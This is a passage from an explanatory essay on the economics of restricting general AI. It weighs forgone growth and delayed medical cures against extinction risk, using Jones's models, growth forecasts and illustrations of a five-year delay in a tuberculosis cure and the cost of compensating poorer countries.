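| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. A rich person gains little from more money but a great deal from living longer, so halving the death rate justifies far more risk than any amount of growth. People therefore lose much more when a cure is delayed than when a pay rise is delayed.

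Poorer people would accept more extinction risk for growth. In the version with γ at 2, an average American consumes $40,000 a year, values a year of life at six times that, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent (10 ÷ 6) for 10 per cent growth. By the same formula, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at 2.5 times that and would accept up to 4 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, a halt would benefit the American and hurt the poorer person.

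Houlden (2024), an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, points out that progress without general AI reduces the loss. If narrow AI achieved half the fall in death rates that Jones imagines from general AI, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would give an acceptable risk of about 18 per cent instead of 29.

Jones says the growth and risk figures in the model are illustrative. The model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and Jones acknowledges that this could justify more caution.

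### How much growth general AI might add

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. One of the lowest comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* finds that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. According to Fortune (2024), Acemoglu's inputs are that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of tasks in the American economy and make each about 14 per cent more productive. Multiplying these gives 0.64 per cent. By June 2026 his estimate was about 0.55 per cent, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

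This method adds up savings on individual tasks, so it leaves out most of the value of a new cure or technology. It is a poor way to estimate what the world would lose by stopping general AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They typically expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance of a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario they expected growth of 3.5 per cent, although their range for 2050 was 1 to 7 per cent.

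Economists who expect modest growth often point to weak links, the slow steps that hold up a whole process, as clinical trials do for new drugs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model around this idea. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model puts output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. The model's fastest scenario reaches growth of 13 per cent a year by then, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, believing that automation will come sooner than the model allows.

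In models of explosive growth, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that the conditions for this are demanding. The table shows what each estimate would mean after ten years. The first two rows use figures from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Estimate | Output after ten years, compared with no boost from AI |
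|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 1.01 times as large |
| Goldman Sachs, if businesses adopt AI widely | 1.07 times |
| Economists' rapid scenario, 3.5% growth instead of 2.5% | 1.10 times |
| Jones's assumption, 10% instead of 2% | 2.1 times |
| Explosive growth, 30% instead of 2% | 11 times |

Weak links could reduce the loss from a ban. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since someone can do great harm by attacking a single weak point, such as the financial system. In the loss formula, delayed benefits lower G, and earlier dangers would raise p.

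Most of these estimates are for the United States, and none shows how much of the growth would reach poorer countries. Poor electricity and internet connections are weak links too, and could keep these countries' share small. But general AI might help them more than richer countries by supplying skills they lack.

### Illustration: a tuberculosis cure five years late

Suppose general AI would have produced a cure for tuberculosis in 2035, and narrow AI produces it in 2040. If TB keeps killing 1.13 million people a year, as it did in 2025, it will kill 5.65 million in those five years. The cure would not have saved all of them, because health services miss about a fifth of cases. If it would have saved half, about 2.8 million people will die because of the delay.

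Gavi's pneumococcal vaccine programme gives a rough idea of what it costs to save a life. Adding the donors' $1.5 billion to about $1.6 billion for doses (three at $3.50 for each of 150 million children) gives about $4,400 for each of the estimated 700,000 lives saved. This excludes delivery costs such as nurses and refrigerators. The table uses $5,000 and a more cautious $20,000 per life saved.

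| Cost of saving one life | Cost of saving 2.8 million | Per year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $20,000 | $56 billion | $11 billion |

Governments could afford this. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend about $14 billion on buildings and equipment every week.

Finding enough lives to save at that price would be harder. The programme would have to prevent about 560,000 deaths a year, and malaria kills only 610,000 people a year. It would therefore need to cover several diseases, and the cost would rise as the easiest cases ran out. It would also have to save people whom other donors would not have saved.

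The calculation fails completely if general AI would have cured most diseases. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and TB causes less than 2 per cent of these deaths. If general AI could prevent half of all deaths, a five-year delay would result in 155 million more deaths. No existing health programme could save that many other people, because most deaths come from ageing and from diseases that medicine can't yet cure.

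### Illustration: one percentage point of growth

Suppose a group of poorer countries produces $10 trillion a year, roughly the output of all low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Suppose also that their economies would grow by 5 per cent a year for ten years with general AI, and by 4 per cent under the rule. The economists' two forecasts for the United States differ by the same amount.

The countries lose $100 billion in the first year and $1.5 trillion in the tenth, for a total of $7.2 trillion over the ten years. Even if they then grew as fast as they would have without the restrictions, they would be about 9 per cent poorer every year afterwards. The table compares the $7.2 trillion with ten years of money from several sources.

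| Source | Ten-year total | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign aid, at about $200 billion a year | $2 trillion | 28% |
| Sanders's fund after a ban, if it paid only people abroad | $1.4 trillion | 19% |
| Climate finance at its 2024 level | $1.4 trillion | 19% |
| The OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment | $25 billion | 0.3% |
| Windfall Clause, for one company earning $200 billion a year | $8 billion | 0.1% |
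| The UN's proposed AI fund | $3 billion | 0.04% |

Much less money is available than the table suggests. Donors cut aid in 2025 and have promised the remaining aid for other purposes, much of the climate finance is loans, and Sanders's fund would pay only Americans.

If general AI added only as much growth as Acemoglu expects, the loss would be about $900 billion over ten years. Rich countries could cover that by increasing aid by a little under half. At Jones's assumed growth rate, no plausible transfer would come close to covering the loss.

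The $7.2 trillion figure also leaves out the chance of catastrophe. The table below includes it, assuming the catastrophe would come at the start.

| Chance of catastrophe | Effect of the rule over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | They lose $7.2 trillion |
| 3% | They lose $3.2 trillion |
| 5.5% | They break even |
| 10% | They gain $6 trillion |

Because the loss of growth continues after the tenth year, the break-even risk rises to about 9 per cent over a long period. A government that bans general AI because it sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction can therefore argue that it owes these countries nothing, while a country that sees no danger will claim trillions from it in compensation.

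Compensating people harmed by general AI would be easier than compensating people who go without it. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers taxing the owners of AI to pay households that lose from it, and notes that the sum available to tax grows with the size of the boom. A rule allowing only narrow AI would prevent that boom, so the larger the benefits people had forgone, the larger the gap between their loss and the money available.

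### What no sum can do

Nobody can compensate people who die waiting for a cure. A government could pay Ben before he died, and the money might make his last years easier or support his family, but it would not replace the decades he might have had.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) explains that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That figure comes from small risks, so it doesn't follow that anyone would accept $10 million in return for certain death. Ben's risk is not small, so we can't use the figure to conclude that enough money would compensate him.

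Saving other people does not compensate him either. If malaria programmes save 2.8 million people while 2.8 million others die of TB, the total number of deaths is the same, but the people who die of TB receive nothing. A government may still be right to fund those programmes, because they do much good.

Such a programme can compensate people before they fall ill. Suppose the delay causes ten more TB deaths in a district of 10,000 people, and new mosquito nets prevent ten malaria deaths there. If everyone in the district faces similar risks, each person has the same chance of survival at the outset as they would have had with the cure. This works only if the nets go to the people the delay endangers, and it does nothing for someone who already has TB.

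The same limit applies to a decision to allow general AI, because nobody could compensate the dead if it caused a catastrophe. Some losses are beyond compensation, which is a reason to take them seriously but does not show which choice is right.

### Which losses are affordable

| Loss | Could governments afford to make it up? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Property taken from AI companies | Yes | Whether they pay only for property and not for lost share value |
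| A few years' delay in curing one disease | Probably, by saving an equal number of other lives | How many lives existing programmes can save cheaply |
| Slower growth in poorer countries | Only if the loss is small | How much growth general AI would have added there |
| A great power's lead in AI | Probably not | How dangerous its government thinks general AI is |
| Years of delay in ending ageing or most diseases | No | Whether general AI could do this, and how soon |

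Investors' losses would be as large as those of the poorer countries in the illustration. Sanders values half of the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies $14 trillion for the whole. If the rule cut their share prices by 60 per cent, as in the earlier example, shareholders would lose $8.4 trillion. Governments could not easily pay that, and they have good reasons not to try.

For ageing and disease, a government could do more by shortening the delay than by paying people for it. If safe general AI would prevent half of all deaths, ending the restriction one month sooner would save about 2.6 million lives, nearly as many as are lost to the five-year delay in the TB illustration. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year on reducing AI's risks is justified in most of the cases the paper considers, even if future generations are given no weight. For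 the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year. If research on that scale made general AI safe sooner, it would help patients whom no compensation fund could help, although some would still die before the research succeeded.
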